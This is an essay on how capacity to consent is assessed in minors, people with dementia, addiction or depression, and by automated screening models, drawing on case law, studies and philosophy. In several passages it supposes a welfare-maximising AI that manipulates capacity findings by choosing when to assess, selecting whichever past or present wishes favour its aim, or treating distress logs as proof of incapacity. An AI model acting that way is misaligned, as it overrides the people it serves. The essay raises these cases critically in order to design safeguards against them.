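In England, a 1969 statute lets 16- and 17-year-olds consent to medical treatment as if they were adults, but it left open whether younger children could. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters under 16, went to court to challenge official guidance that allowed doctors, in exceptional cases, to prescribe contraception to girls under 16 without telling their parents. The Court of Appeal sided with her and favoured a fixed limit of 16 because it would make the law certain.

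The House of Lords reversed that decision in *Gillick v. West Norfolk and Wisbech Area Health Authority* (1985). Lord Scarman held that a parent's right to decide about treatment ends once the child has enough understanding and intelligence "to understand fully what is proposed". Whether a particular child has reached that point is a question of fact. He argued that growing up is continuous, so courts would make the law artificial if they imposed a fixed limit, though Parliament could still choose one.

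Scarman's test is harder to meet than the one adults face. An adult need only understand the relevant information when it is explained in simple language, while a girl asking for contraception must also be mature enough to understand the moral and family questions it raises. He also spoke of a child old enough "to exercise a wise choice in his or her own interests". An assessor who took the word "wise" literally would apply to children the kind of outcome test that the 2005 act rules out for adults.

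Other countries have different rules. Hein and colleagues report an age of 12 for the Netherlands and 15 for Denmark, while Switzerland and most Canadian provinces assess each child individually. A fixed age is a status rule, so an AI that has the child's date of birth has nothing to interpret, but the rule misclassifies children who develop early or late.

### What structured tests find

*The Competency of Children and Adolescents to Make Informed Treatment Decisions* (Weithorn and Campbell, 1982) compared 96 people aged 9, 14, 18 and 21 on hypothetical treatment choices. The 14-year-olds did as well as the adults. The 9-year-olds were worse at understanding the information and reasoning about it, but their preferences were about as reasonable as everyone else's. They might therefore have failed a functional test of capacity even though they would have passed an outcome test.

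The largest recent study, *Accuracy of the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research* (2014), found a lower threshold. Hein, Troost and colleagues used the MacArthur interview for research decisions to assess 161 Dutch patients aged 6 to 18 who were eligible to join real medical studies, and compared the results with experts' judgments. Children younger than 9.6 years were unlikely to be competent, and those older than 11.2 probably were. The age that best separated competent children from those who weren't was 10.4.

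The interview classed 100 of the 161 children as competent and 61 as not. Based on the published error rates, even an age cutoff of 10.4 years would have wrongly excluded about 19 of the 100 and wrongly included about 10 of the 61.

The interview scores only partly matched the experts' judgments. If the researchers had picked at random one child the experts considered competent and one they did not, the competent child would have had the higher score about 78% of the time. The study also had no adult group, so it does not show that 11-year-olds decide as well as adults. Experts can also be unsure what counts as competence in a child. In *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent*, a pilot with 17 children who could have a genetic test for heart disease, the experts disagreed about most of the children. Their combined judgment was that 12 were competent, but 16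 passed the structured interview.

These results also come from calm conversations. Researchers on adolescence distinguish "cold" decisions, which people make with time to think and little emotion, from "hot" ones, which they make under pressure or strong feeling. Hein and colleagues consider joining a study a mostly cold decision, because children can review the information and talk to their parents first. Treatment decisions are more likely to be hot when time is short or the risks are serious. The abilities involved mature at different ages, according to *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, and Hein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people do not fully appreciate long-term consequences until about 21. So a 12-year-old who passes a capacity test in calm conditions may still decide badly in an emergency department.

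Adults, like children, make worse decisions when they are frightened, but nobody concludes from this that adults in general lack capacity. If an operation can wait, the assessor can let a frightened child calm down and then ask again. An AI that controls the timing should also have to wait and ask again, and should have to record why if it doesn't.

### When a capable minor refuses

English courts have given a capable minor's consent more force than her refusal. In *Re W* (1992), a case about a 16-year-old with anorexia, Lord Donaldson compared consent to a flak jacket that protects a doctor from being sued. The doctor needs only one, and can get it from a capable child, somebody with parental responsibility or the court. If the child refuses, the doctor can still get consent from either of the others.

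The courts also have a duty to protect children's welfare. In *Re X (A Child)* (2020), Sir James Munby said that a court may override the decision of even a child who passes the *Gillick* test. He added that courts are very reluctant to do so and act only on clear evidence of a serious risk to health or possible death.

Most of these cases involve Jehovah's Witnesses, whose faith forbids blood transfusions. Law & Religion UK's *Jehovah’s Witnesses and blood transfusion* (2026) describes Child A, a 14-year-old Scottish girl who refused blood, even in an emergency, before a procedure that was very unlikely to require it. Scottish Legal News' *Judge backs doctors over teen’s refusal of blood transfusion on religious grounds* reports that the judge, Lady Tait, authorised a transfusion in case one became necessary. According to Casemine, a legal database, she followed an English approach for minors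 who have capacity, which starts with how likely and how serious the danger is. Irish Legal News' *High Court* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an Irish judge made a similar order about a pregnant 16-year-old, to avoid what he called her "tragic and needless death".

The age cutoff can look arbitrary in these cases. *Jehovah's Witnesses and blood products* (Law & Religion UK, 2024) describes a patient who was 17 years and 7 months old when a hospital trust asked the court to let doctors give him blood if he bled badly during surgery. Five months later he would have been an adult, and his refusal would have been binding if he had capacity.

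A judge who follows this doctrine can say that the minor has capacity and that the court will overrule her anyway, instead of pretending that she lacks capacity. Culver and Gert wanted this kind of openness. But the doctrine is safe only because a hospital has to bring evidence of grave danger to a judge who did not propose the treatment. If designers shortened the doctrine to "a minor's refusal yields to her best interests", their AI would apply an outcome test to everybody under 18.

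### Language models and the child's future self

In *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025) propose that language models explain treatment to children in age-appropriate terms, answer questions between appointments and help families set out their disagreements. They would still have clinicians assess capacity, and they leave open whether a model could ever help with that, because capacity findings are delicate and legally protected.

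Allen and colleagues are most cautious about refusals. Before a patient decides, a model may give reasons for treatment. Once a capable young person has made an informed refusal, prompting her to reconsider may amount to coercion, especially since software can repeat the prompt indefinitely, unlike a doctor in a time-limited appointment.

They also want the model to watch for distress, hesitation and repeated questions about the same risk, and to alert a clinician. This could protect a child whose parents are pressuring her. But a welfare-maximising AI could use the log of these signs to argue that she is too confused to refuse. A designer could prevent this by letting the log trigger a conversation with a clinician but barring the AI from citing it as evidence of incapacity.

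In their invented example, Emily is 11 and has a worsening curve in her spine. Surgeons recommend fusing part of it, but she is afraid of losing the flexibility she needs for gymnastics. She eventually agrees. Suppose instead that she refuses, and can clearly explain the operation and her reasons. The AI predicts that the operation would lower her welfare by 20 points before she turns 18 and raise it by 50 points afterwards.

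One view is that if Emily has the abilities, her present values should count as an adult's would. But Hein and colleagues observe that children may not yet have stable long-term goals, so a child can reason competently from values she will later drop, and regret the result. Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should keep important options available until the child is old enough to choose among them. Adults' values change too, and nobody overrides a capable 25-year-old's decision for the sake of the person she will be at 40, so the case for treating Emily differently depends on her values being much less settled than an adult's.

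The future adult's opinion is also an unreliable guide because it will depend on what happens to Emily now. She may be glad of her straight back if the surgeons operate, or of seven more years of gymnastics if they don't. An AI that claims her future self would thank it is citing the approval of a self that its own choice would help create.

A check for minors therefore has to establish Emily's age from a record, which country's rules apply, and who else has authority over this decision. If the rules call for individual assessment, the check also has to establish whether she can explain the decision in her own words when she is calm. It should include this step whether she agrees or refuses. Hein and colleagues cite evidence that doctors and researchers tend to judge a child competent when her decision matches their own idea of her interests.

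### Why a dementia diagnosis does not settle capacity

Dementia affects some of the four abilities more than others. Someone with early Alzheimer's disease may forget the name of a drug within minutes but still know that she would rather be in some pain than be drowsy all day.

*Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients* measured decision-making capacity in 30 patients from a private psychiatric practice in Düsseldorf and 30 people without dementia. Everyone considered a hypothetical treatment for Alzheimer's disease and answered questions from an adapted MacCAT-T. After adjustment for age, sex and education, the groups differed significantly only in understanding. The patients averaged 5.08 out of 6 for understanding and the controls averaged 5.50.

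| Ability | Patients' average | Controls' average | Maximum | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5.08 | 5.50 | 6 | 0.031 |
| Appreciation | 3.97 | 4.00 | 4 | 0.324 |
| Reasoning | 7.27 | 7.53 | 8 | 0.155 |
| Expressing a choice | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2 | 0.154 |

Whether someone was a patient or a control explained about 8% of the variation in understanding that remained after the adjustments (partial η² = 0.082), so the two groups overlapped a great deal. If the raw scores were roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen patient would outscore a randomly chosen control about 30% of the time. An AI that inferred incapacity from the diagnosis would be wrong about many of these patients.

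The study was too small to show that the other three abilities were intact. For each ability, it had an 18% to 32% chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. The patients were also on average seven years older than the controls and were four times as likely to have a degree, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for these differences.

The researchers also tested whether visual aids would help. They randomly assigned 14 of the patients to see a brain scan, a diagram of the drug's effect and the drug in its box, while 16 had the ordinary interview. Those shown the aids averaged 4.85 for understanding and the others 5.27, a difference that could easily be chance. The scan and the diagram may have been too complicated. The study was too small to show that visual aids are useless, but its result means a designer can't assume they will help. The AI would have to check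 whether each person understood more with the aid than without it.

Capacity also fluctuates. Many people with dementia are more confused in the evening, an infection can make them much worse for a week, and in dementia with Lewy bodies alertness can change within hours. If a decision can wait, whoever checks capacity should test the person at their best time of day and compare their answers over several days. If a woman forgets every earlier conversation but says each morning, for the same reason, that she wants to stay at home, her choice is more stable than her memory would suggest.

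If she has capacity at those times, others must respect her refusal as they would any adult's, whatever she said ten years ago. The philosophical dispute about earlier wishes concerns people who have lost capacity for the decision.

### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a real woman with Alzheimer's called Margo. A medical student who visited her thought her one of the happiest people he had known. She read mysteries, though her place in the book seemed to jump from day to day, and she painted much the same picture in each art class. Dworkin imagines that Margo, while still well, signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

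Dworkin would honour the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good by her own convictions. On his view, we respect people's choices, even bad ones, mainly so that they can shape their whole lives according to those convictions. Margo can no longer see her life as a whole, so she can't exercise that kind of autonomy or revise what she decided when she could. She also still has her critical interests, even if she has forgotten them. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil her life, treating her makes her life worse by her own standards, however much she enjoys it.

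Rebecca Dresser, a professor of law, objected that this gives far too much power to a document. People who sign such a document usually know little about what living with dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can't change their minds in a way Dworkin would accept. Many people also live day to day and don't think the end of their life has to fit the rest of it. Dresser has also questioned whether someone with severe dementia is always sufficiently the same person for the earlier wishes to bind her. She would protect Margo's present interest in going on living.

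In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska rejected an assumption behind Dworkin's argument. She argued that people can still value things after losing their grasp of their lives as a whole. Someone who values a thing, rather than just wanting it, thinks she would be making a mistake if she stopped caring about it, and her sense of her own worth may depend on it. Jaworska's examples include a retired scientist with Alzheimer's who dismissed the games at his day centre as filler but was proud to help with a psychologist's research. He needed other people to work out how he could take part, but the values were his own current ones. For Jaworska, such a person's present values have authority over his earlier ones, and carers should help him act on them, not just keep him comfortable.

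Jaworska seems right that losing the ability to plan doesn't mean losing the ability to care about things, so an AI should check for both. It could ask what the person would miss, what she is proud of and whether she would mind no longer caring about these things. But as with Szmukler's distinction between will and preference, an AI could record a value that conflicts with its goals as a passing want.

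### Fixing whose view counts

Suppose Ruth is now 80, has moderate dementia and lacks capacity to decide where to live. The AI still expects her to be better off in supported housing. In one version, she said at 70 that she would never live there, but after a week in the building she asks to stay. The AI can cite her present wishes, as Dresser might. In another version, she said at 70 that she should move if she ever developed dementia, but now she resists leaving her home. The AI can cite her earlier wishes, as Dworkin might. Ruth moves in both versions, and the AI can support each move with a respectable philosophical argument.

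If Ruth's earlier and present selves each have an independent 50% chance of agreeing to a proposal, a rule that names one of them as the authority lets the AI proceed half the time. An AI that can choose which self to follow after hearing both can proceed three quarters of the time (1 − 0.5²). If it can also appeal to the values it reads into her behaviour, and these have the same independent chance of favouring the proposal, the figure rises to seven eighths (1 − 0.5³). Emily has even less protection, because nobody can consult her adult self and the AI has to supply that self's answer.

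The English best-interests test leaves this gap open because it lets decision-makers choose how to weigh past wishes against present ones. A judge with no stake in the result can use that freedom to avoid a cruel decision, but a welfare-maximising AI will use it to justify whichever option it predicts will produce the most welfare. The AI also gains more from finding that Ruth lacks capacity, because it can then choose whether to follow her past or present wishes.

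So somebody has to set a rule for which self has authority before the AI forecasts what would be best for Ruth. The rule might follow Jaworska and give priority to a person's present values for as long as she has any. It might also treat life-saving treatment differently from housing, if it defines the categories in advance. Ruth could choose the rule herself while she has capacity, perhaps in an advance directive. Any such rule will sometimes give a bad answer, and many people think Dworkin's answer about Margo is a bad one.

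The AI should not choose the rule for when a person's present wishes prevail, even years before the rule applies. It may be able to predict that people with dementia will mostly agree to what it suggests, and it would then have reason to recommend that present wishes always prevail.

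## People with addictions and people in acute distress

People with addictions or in acute distress often understand a decision well, whereas doubts about the capacity of a child or a person with dementia usually begin with what the person can understand. A man may know what heroin does to him and take it anyway, and a depressed woman may be able to recite the success rate of a treatment she refuses. If such people lack capacity, the problem must lie in how they want, value or weigh things, which is much harder to observe than understanding.

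### Consenting to a drug one depends on

In several countries, doctors have prescribed pharmaceutical heroin to people whose addiction resisted other treatment. *An ethical defense of safer supply* (Krieger, 2026) cites a review of the randomised trials, which found that the treatment compared well with methadone and morphine on patients' health, street drug use and crime. Such trials need the participants' consent, but in 2002 the philosopher Louis Charland argued that people dependent on heroin are not competent to give it.

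Henden (2023), in *Addiction and autonomy*, sets out Charland's argument that people with severe heroin addiction cannot weigh information rationally when deciding about their own heroin use. Charland reasons that weighing risks against benefits requires a fairly stable set of values, but severe addiction inflates the value of the drug, and a person's preferences reverse as they move through craving, use and withdrawal. He compares this with severe depression, in which people care too little about risks. He had in mind people with severe addiction who had not been helped by other treatments, had other disorders and were in dire circumstances.

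If Charland is right about consent, a similar argument would apply to refusals. An AI could disregard a man's refusal to enter a detoxification clinic on the grounds that he cannot weigh anything that involves heroin.

In an earlier paper also called *Addiction and autonomy* (2006), the philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied that people who approach researchers about a trial are likely to be sober and so able to think rationally. They argue that an outside force removes autonomy only if it is irresistible, and that the desire for heroin is a strong appetite that people can resist. They also deny that wanting something harmful is evidence of irrational or compulsive thinking, a point that counts against any outcome test.

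The evidence suggests that people with addictions can resist their desire for drugs. Henden notes that they respond to incentives to abstain, and that many give up voluntarily. But a desire can undermine autonomy without being irresistible. A man who hands over his wallet at knifepoint could have refused, but most people would not say he chose freely. *Pleasure and Addiction* accepts that the content of a desire should not matter, but argues that dissatisfaction and repeated failed attempts to quit still call a person's autonomy into question. An assessor can at least check for those without judging whether drug use is a good way to live.

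Krieger's answer to the dispute seems the best one. Addiction weakens a person's ability to choose between using and abstaining, but it does not determine which source of the drug he prefers. Someone who will use heroin anyway can compare a clean, measured supply with a contaminated one, and his wish to avoid infection or death is a reason like anyone else's. He may therefore have capacity to join the trial even if his capacity to decide about abstaining is in doubt. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, also favour deciding case by case, and hold that only some people can consent voluntarily.

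### A judgment that changes as the drug gets closer

The philosopher Neil Levy thinks that people with addictions take drugs because they want to, but that addiction still impairs their autonomy. On his account, as Henden describes it, their judgment about what is best shifts when a chance to use drugs is near. The mechanism is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first as the delay grows, then more slowly.

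Suppose a woman values a reward at A / (1 + D), where A is its worth on arrival and D is the delay in days. Drinking on Friday is worth 40 to her. Staying sober is worth 100, but the benefit arrives three days later. On Monday, drinking is worth 40/5 = 8 and sobriety 100/8 = 12.5, so she sincerely judges that she should stay sober. On Friday, drinking is worth 40 and sobriety 100/4 = 25. The two are tied on Thursday, and her judgment then reverses although she has learned nothing new. If she discounted by the same percentage for each day of delay, her preference would never reverse.

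She might explain her choice well on both Monday and Friday, so an AI could get the answer it wants by choosing the day of the assessment. On Levy's account, she cannot carry out her long-standing plans. Henden objects that this does not explain how addiction could impair the autonomy of people who have no real wish to stop. He also doubts Charland's inference that people whose values change cannot weigh information, because people without addictions often change their minds too, sometimes to their detriment, without being significantly irrational.

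In *Addiction, Autonomy, and Informed Consent* (2015), Levy accepts that addiction impairs autonomy but argues that people with addictions can still consent to take part in drug trials, because the impairment arises only in certain circumstances. Krieger warns that someone might choose a small dose now over a far larger one tomorrow. Researchers can reduce that risk by asking for consent well before the first dose, when the person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal.

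### Intoxication, withdrawal and dependence

Intoxication impairs capacity. In *A brief assessment of capacity to consent instrument*, Martel, Klein and colleagues (2018) asked 415 intoxicated emergency patients ten questions about consenting to research. Their average blood alcohol was 227 mg/dL, nearly three times the usual American driving limit. Only 16 (3.9%) answered every question correctly, which was the study's threshold for capacity. Of 287 patients interviewed again once sober, 182 did not remember the questionnaire.

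A perfect score is a strict requirement. Someone with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only 35% of the time. The 16 who passed had an average alcohol level of 182 mg/dL, so a high reading does not prove incapacity either.

Clinicians are also poor at recognising intoxication. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare* (Smith, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study in an American trauma centre in which staff misclassified 17% of sober patients. In older research, clinicians more often mistook sober patients for drunk when the patients were young, male, dishevelled or apparently poor. Experience did not seem to help. Some neurological conditions look like drunkenness, so an AI that hears slurred speech and waits for the person to sober up could miss a stroke.

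Waiting until the drug wears off does not suit everyone, because a person who depends on it may then be in withdrawal. *A brief tool to assess capacity to consent for medical care*, a protocol for assessing homeless people with substance problems, notes that some of them may be better able to consent while under the influence.

Dependence alone has a much smaller effect. *Decision-making capacity for research participation among addicted people* (Morán-Sánchez, Luna and colleagues, 2016) compared 50 people who had mild physical illnesses with 53 Spanish outpatients who had problems with alcohol, cannabis, cocaine or several drugs. The study excluded anyone intoxicated or in acute withdrawal. Each person considered an imaginary trial of a headache drug and answered the MacArthur interview for research decisions. The researchers judged that 17 of the 52 outpatients with complete results (32.7%)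 lacked capacity, compared with 16% of the other group.

Morán-Sánchez and colleagues treat this difference as not significant (p = 0.05), but with groups this small the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points. The patients were also less educated, and only general cognitive ability predicted incapacity in the study's final analysis. Two thirds of the patients had capacity, so the result does not justify an AI inferring incapacity from an addiction. It also does not refute Charland, because the study included nobody whose problem was heroin, and a decision about a headache drug would not involve craving.

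Hospital records contain little about decisions that do involve the drug. In *Managing Dual Diagnosis Patients and the Importance of Assessing Capacity*, Hyndman, Ricciardi and colleagues (2025) searched the records of 696 psychiatric admissions in London and found 243 with a capacity assessment. Only five of those assessments concerned the patient's understanding of the harm substances do. A model trained on these records would have almost no examples of this kind to learn from.

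### Depression, self-harm and the wish to die

Most people with depression, even those in hospital, do adequately on tests of the four abilities. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes a 1995 study by Grisso and Appelbaum of 92 inpatients with major depression. Twenty-two were impaired in understanding, appreciation or reasoning, and half of those 22 were impaired in appreciation.

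Henden cites work arguing that hopelessness, guilt or fear can leave people unable to imagine ever feeling differently, so they never consider that they might recover. These tests may miss this, but an assessor can ask about it directly. If a patient says "Nothing will ever help me", that is a prediction, and the assessor can find out whether the patient can consider evidence against it. A capable patient is still entitled to decide that treatment might help but that they don't want to go through it, because that is a judgment of value.

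After self-harm, the assessor has to judge whether the person can make the decision they face now, which is usually whether to accept treatment. The self-harm is a good reason to assess capacity. But someone who is sedated, drunk or frightened on reaching hospital may be thinking clearly two days later, so an early finding of incapacity needs an early review. Nor does self-harm prove lasting incapacity. The Court of Protection upheld C's refusal of dialysis even though C had taken an overdose about two months before.

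The wish to die is especially easy to treat as proof of incapacity. An assessor may reason that nobody in her right mind would want to die, so the patient must be ill and therefore cannot decide. The only evidence in that argument is the choice itself, so it is the outcome approach with a diagnosis added. It would also deny capacity to the woman with the gangrenous foot, who accepts death to keep her leg. Suicidal feelings often pass and death is permanent, which is a strong reason to intervene quickly and offer help, but the patient's capacity still has to be assessed.

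### Values that may come from the illness

Anorexia nervosa raises the same problem in patients who often reason well. In 2006 the psychiatrist Jacinta Tan and colleagues discussed interviews with ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and with eight sets of parents. The patients generally did well on the MacCAT-T, but in the interviews some described thinness as more important than almost anything else, even survival. Tan and colleagues argued that anorexia can compromise competence by changing what a person values, in ways the usual tests do not detect.

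The argument has some force. If an illness makes a girl care more about her weight than her life, and she cared about other things before it and does again afterwards, refusing food for that reason may reflect the illness more than it reflects her. Henden describes something similar in John, a recovering alcoholic. His doctor had warned him that drinking would probably kill him. He believed it, but the warning seemed "dim, distant, blurry" and he bought a litre of vodka. When he was eleven years sober, he found life without alcohol much better.

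John's later approval is weak evidence because becoming sober changed his values, just as spinal surgery would change the values behind Emily's adult opinion of it. It is also weak because nobody interviews the people who didn't recover. Pathological values are hard to define, too. An assessor who defines them by content is judging the outcome again, while one who defines them by cause needs to explain why anorexia disqualifies a value when a bereavement or a religious conversion doesn't.

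In a particular case, it would help to know whether the value appeared with the illness, whether it weakens when the patient's weight is restored, and whether she regards it as foreign to her. The last matters most because it does not depend on the assessor's opinion of how she should live. But a patient who fully identifies with her anorexia would never call the value foreign, and some such patients will die if everyone respects their refusals. A designer who would override these patients when they have not been shown to be unable to weigh information would need a separate rule, openly defended as hard paternalism.

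### Acting while capacity is unknown

In an emergency, there may be no time to settle any of this. According to *The Capacity Conundrum in Emergency Medicine*, 500,000 emergency patients a year leave against medical advice, some of them intoxicated. Those who leave include people whom doctors have revived from an opioid overdose with naloxone. Naloxone can wear off before the opioid does, so doctors usually recommend a period of observation, which patients frequently refuse.

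The right model is Mill's bystander at the damaged bridge, who may stop a man from crossing just long enough to find out whether he knows it is unsafe. Keeping someone in hospital for an hour leaves the decision open, unlike letting him die. English law allows similar caution under section 48 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which lets a court make an interim order when there is reason to believe that someone lacks capacity and acting without delay is in their best interests.

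The same reasoning would give a welfare-maximising AI a great deal of power. If a death counts as 100 and an hour's wrongful detention as 1, the earlier formula for overriding, p > D / (D + H), allows detention at a 1% chance of incapacity. Almost anyone presents a 1% chance. So the emergency rule needs conditions that the AI cannot meet just by predicting more harm:

- The harm is likely within hours and would be irreversible.
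- Something besides the refusal gives reason to doubt capacity, such as confusion or a recent overdose.
- The intervention does no more than keep the decision open, and it ends once a person with authority has assessed capacity.
- Nobody already knows the answer, for instance from a valid advance refusal that covers the situation.

Such a rule would allow an AI to call an ambulance for a man who has stopped answering coherently, but not to move Ruth on the grounds that she might fall this winter.

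### How these criteria reach everyone else

*Revive and Refuse* (2024), by Marshall, Derse and colleagues, argues that some refusals after an overdose are not autonomous even when the patient appears to have capacity. It draws on evidence that opioid addiction alters how people judge risk, plan and value later rewards. An editorial response, *From Opioid Overdose to LVAD Refusals*, finds much the same features in heart-failure patients who refuse an implanted pump.

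One of these patients had a 60% chance of surviving a year without the pump. He recalled the figure accurately and said a truck could hit him while he changed a tyre: "Everything's a risk." The editorial takes this as a sign of impaired risk evaluation. Others refused the pump because tubes and wires were "not me", and the editorial suggests they may have failed to foresee how well they would adapt. It says these biases can impair autonomy without removing capacity. But it also says that decisions which are truly not the patient's own are strong evidence against capacity, and an AI could easily confuse the two claims.

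Ruth would do no better under these criteria. Her attachment to her kitchen is a strong emotion. She gives more weight to the misery of moving than to a fall that may never happen, and she probably underestimates how well she would settle in. If a check looks for five such signs, and each appears independently in 30% of ordinary refusals, about 83% of those refusals (1 − 0.7⁵) will show at least one.

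An AI can also use theories of inauthentic desire against a person whatever she says about her addiction. If a woman says she hates her drinking, the AI can cite Levy and conclude that she drinks against her will. If she says she likes it, the AI can cite Henden, who argues that even a willing addict may lack autonomy because the drug has crowded out her other values. Henden limits this claim to severe addiction and says that reduced autonomy does not by itself settle capacity. An AI that ignored both qualifications could dismiss anything she said.

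A capacity check should not treat a craving, a strong emotion or a suspect value as evidence of incapacity in itself. The AI should have to show what the person could not do with the information about this particular decision, and it should treat the same failure as evidence of incapacity even when she agrees with the AI.

### A grieving seller and a gambler

Martin's wife died five weeks ago. He wants to sell their house this month for 10% below its valuation, because he can't bear to walk past her study. Joanne lost £900 on online slot machines last month and refuses a block on gambling payments. Their AI predicts that both will regret these decisions.

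| | Martin, selling the house | Joanne, refusing the block |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | On a calm morning, and again a few days later | On a day when she hasn't gambled, with her bank statement in front of her |
| Supports capacity | He knows the price, the valuation and where he will live, and knows he can't undo the sale | She knows roughly what she has lost, and accepts that players lose on average |
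| Counts against capacity | After explanations, he still thinks his wife will need the house, or his decision changes every time | After explanations, she still insists that a win is due and will cover the rent |
| Does not count | Crying, haste or the low price | Craving, the size of her losses or her enjoyment of the game |

If Martin gives the same answer on both days and understands the sale, he has capacity to make it. The AI can point out that he could let the house for a year and decide later, but he may turn that down.

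Suppose Joanne has asked for the block on three Sunday mornings and cancelled it each time on a Friday night, halfway through a session. That is the reversal Levy describes, and it gives the AI good reason to distrust a refusal she makes while gambling and to ask her again the next day. The AI could also offer her a restriction she chooses in advance. But if she refuses the block on Sundays as well, pays her rent and says she would rather spend her spare money on slot machines than on holidays, she has capacity to refuse it.

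## Automated checks already in use and the errors they make at scale

Ruth's household AI is hypothetical, but software already estimates whether real people are confused, under 18 or in acute distress. Researchers have built a model that flags older emergency patients who may lack capacity, though they have tested it only on past records. ChatGPT predicts its users' ages and checks their messages for signs of distress.

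### A model for emergency patients

*Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients* (Sandlin, Arze and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 51,195 people aged 65 and over who came to a Boston emergency department between 2008 and 2019. The records contain no standard measure of capacity, so three clinicians judged it from 2,000 charts, looking for signs such as confusion, delirium, psychosis or very unstable vital signs. All three agreed that 335 patients lacked capacity and that 373 had it. They labelled the other 1,292 (64.6%) "uncertain", and the researchers left these patients out when they measured the model's accuracy.

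The model combines simple rules about vital signs, how urgent the case seemed at triage, how the patient arrived, and the presenting complaint. Staff had typed the complaints as free text, and ChatGPT sorted them by whether they suggested incapacity. Each rule outputs +1 for incapacity, −1 for capacity, or 0 if there is no evidence either way.

The researchers used expectation–maximisation to decide how much each rule should count. The method starts with a guess about how reliable each rule is and uses it to estimate every patient's probability of incapacity. It then treats those estimates as the answers, recalculates the rules' reliability, and repeats until the figures stop changing. This saves people the work of supplying correct answers, but the method can learn only from how the rules agree with each other.

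Agreement between two rules is weaker evidence of incapacity when both detect the same thing. Suppose each rule flags 60% of patients who lack capacity and 20% of those who have it, so that a flag triples the odds of incapacity. If 10% of patients lack capacity, the odds start at 1 to 9, and two flags raise them to 9 to 9, a probability of 50%, provided the rules' errors are independent. But if both rules are detecting the same severe physical illness, the second flag adds nothing and the probability is only 25%. Sandlin and colleagues found modest correlations between their rules, which limits the problem in their data. The error would be larger if an AI counted a missed appointment, an unpaid bill and a muddled phone call as three separate signs that Ruth lacks capacity, when one week of flu explained them all.

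The model used a cutoff meant to flag no more than 15% of patients and was tested on 284 of the patients whose status the clinicians had agreed on. It flagged 37 of the 134 who lacked capacity, a sensitivity of 27.6%, and 7 of the 150 who had capacity, for a specificity of 95.3%. So 84% of its flags were right, but it missed 97 of the people who lacked capacity.

These figures measure the model's agreement with clinicians' reading of the charts. Sandlin and colleagues stress that the clinicians' labels are only a proxy for capacity at the bedside. If a doctor doesn't notice that a patient is confused, the chart may look ordinary, and the London and Lausanne hospital studies found that doctors often miss such patients. The clinicians also considered some of the same evidence as the model's rules, including the vital signs and complaints, so some of the agreement reflects this shared evidence.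 The category given to the complaint matched the label for 705 of the 708 patients with an agreed label.

Leaving out the uncertain patients probably also makes the model look more accurate than it is, since doctors would most want help with those patients. When the researchers ran it on everyone, it flagged 7,680 people, or 15.0%. If 10% of all patients lacked capacity and the measured error rates applied to everyone, it would have flagged only about 7%. For those rates to produce 15%, about 45% of older emergency patients would have to lack capacity. A likelier explanation is that the model wrongly flags capable people more often when their charts are unclear. If 10% lacked capacity and the sensitivity stayed the same, the model would have to wrongly flag nearly 14% of capable patients to reach 15%, and only 18% of its flags would be right.

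The model uses a status approach, because it classifies each patient by features she shares with others. Nobody asks her anything, and the model has no information about the decision she faces. In the reviewed charts, 73% of patients labelled as lacking capacity had come by ambulance, compared with 34% of those labelled as having it. If Ruth fell and sensibly called an ambulance, the model could be more likely to classify her as lacking capacity.

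That is tolerable for Sandlin and colleagues' purpose, which is to prompt a clinician to look again. They call the work a proof of concept and say it needs testing on current patients and at other hospitals before anyone uses it in care.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Like doctors' findings of incapacity, the model's flags are less reliable where incapacity is rarer. If p is the proportion of screened people who lack capacity, s the model's sensitivity and f the rate at which it flags capable people, then

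share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p)).

The table applies the measured rates, s = 0.276 and f = 0.047, to 10,000 people.

| Proportion lacking capacity | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47%, as in the test group | 1,298 | 247 | 84% |
| 26%, as among medical inpatients | 718 | 345 | 68% |
| 10% | 276 | 420 | 40% |
| 3%, about the rate in healthy older people | 83 | 453 | 15% |

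The 84% came from a test group in which nearly half the patients lacked capacity, because the researchers had excluded everyone they were unsure about. In a group where 10% lack capacity, more of the same model's flags would be wrong than right. These figures are also uncertain, because the rate of false flags is based on seven people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 9%, so at 10% prevalence, anywhere from about 60% to 25% of flags could be correct.

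At 10% prevalence, 7.8% of the people the model does not flag still lack capacity, so an unflagged person is only slightly less likely than average to lack it. A busy doctor who took the absence of a flag as reassurance would miss most of the people who lack capacity.

Designers can also work backwards from the share of incapacity findings they want to be right. For 90% to be right in a population where 3% lack capacity, a check with this model's sensitivity could wrongly flag only about one capable person in a thousand, roughly a fiftieth of the measured rate.

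A human assessment after the flag makes findings of incapacity much more likely to be right. Suppose a clinician sees everyone who received one of the 276 true and 420 false flags at 10% prevalence. If she recognises incapacity in 42% of those who lack capacity and wrongly finds it in 5% of those who have capacity, as in Sessums and Zembrzuska's review, she will correctly find 116 people incapable and wrongly find 21 incapable. About 85% of her findings of incapacity would be right. But this assumes that the flag does not influence her. If seeing the flag tripled her rate of false findings, she would wrongly find 63 people incapable, and only 65% of her findings of incapacity would be right.

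MacIntyre and colleagues expect AI to identify the patients who clearly have or lack capacity, so that staff need only limited effort to confirm its predictions. This looks risky because the clinician's independent assessment removes most of the false flags, and she can't tell which confident predictions are wrong until she has done it.

### ChatGPT's guesses about age

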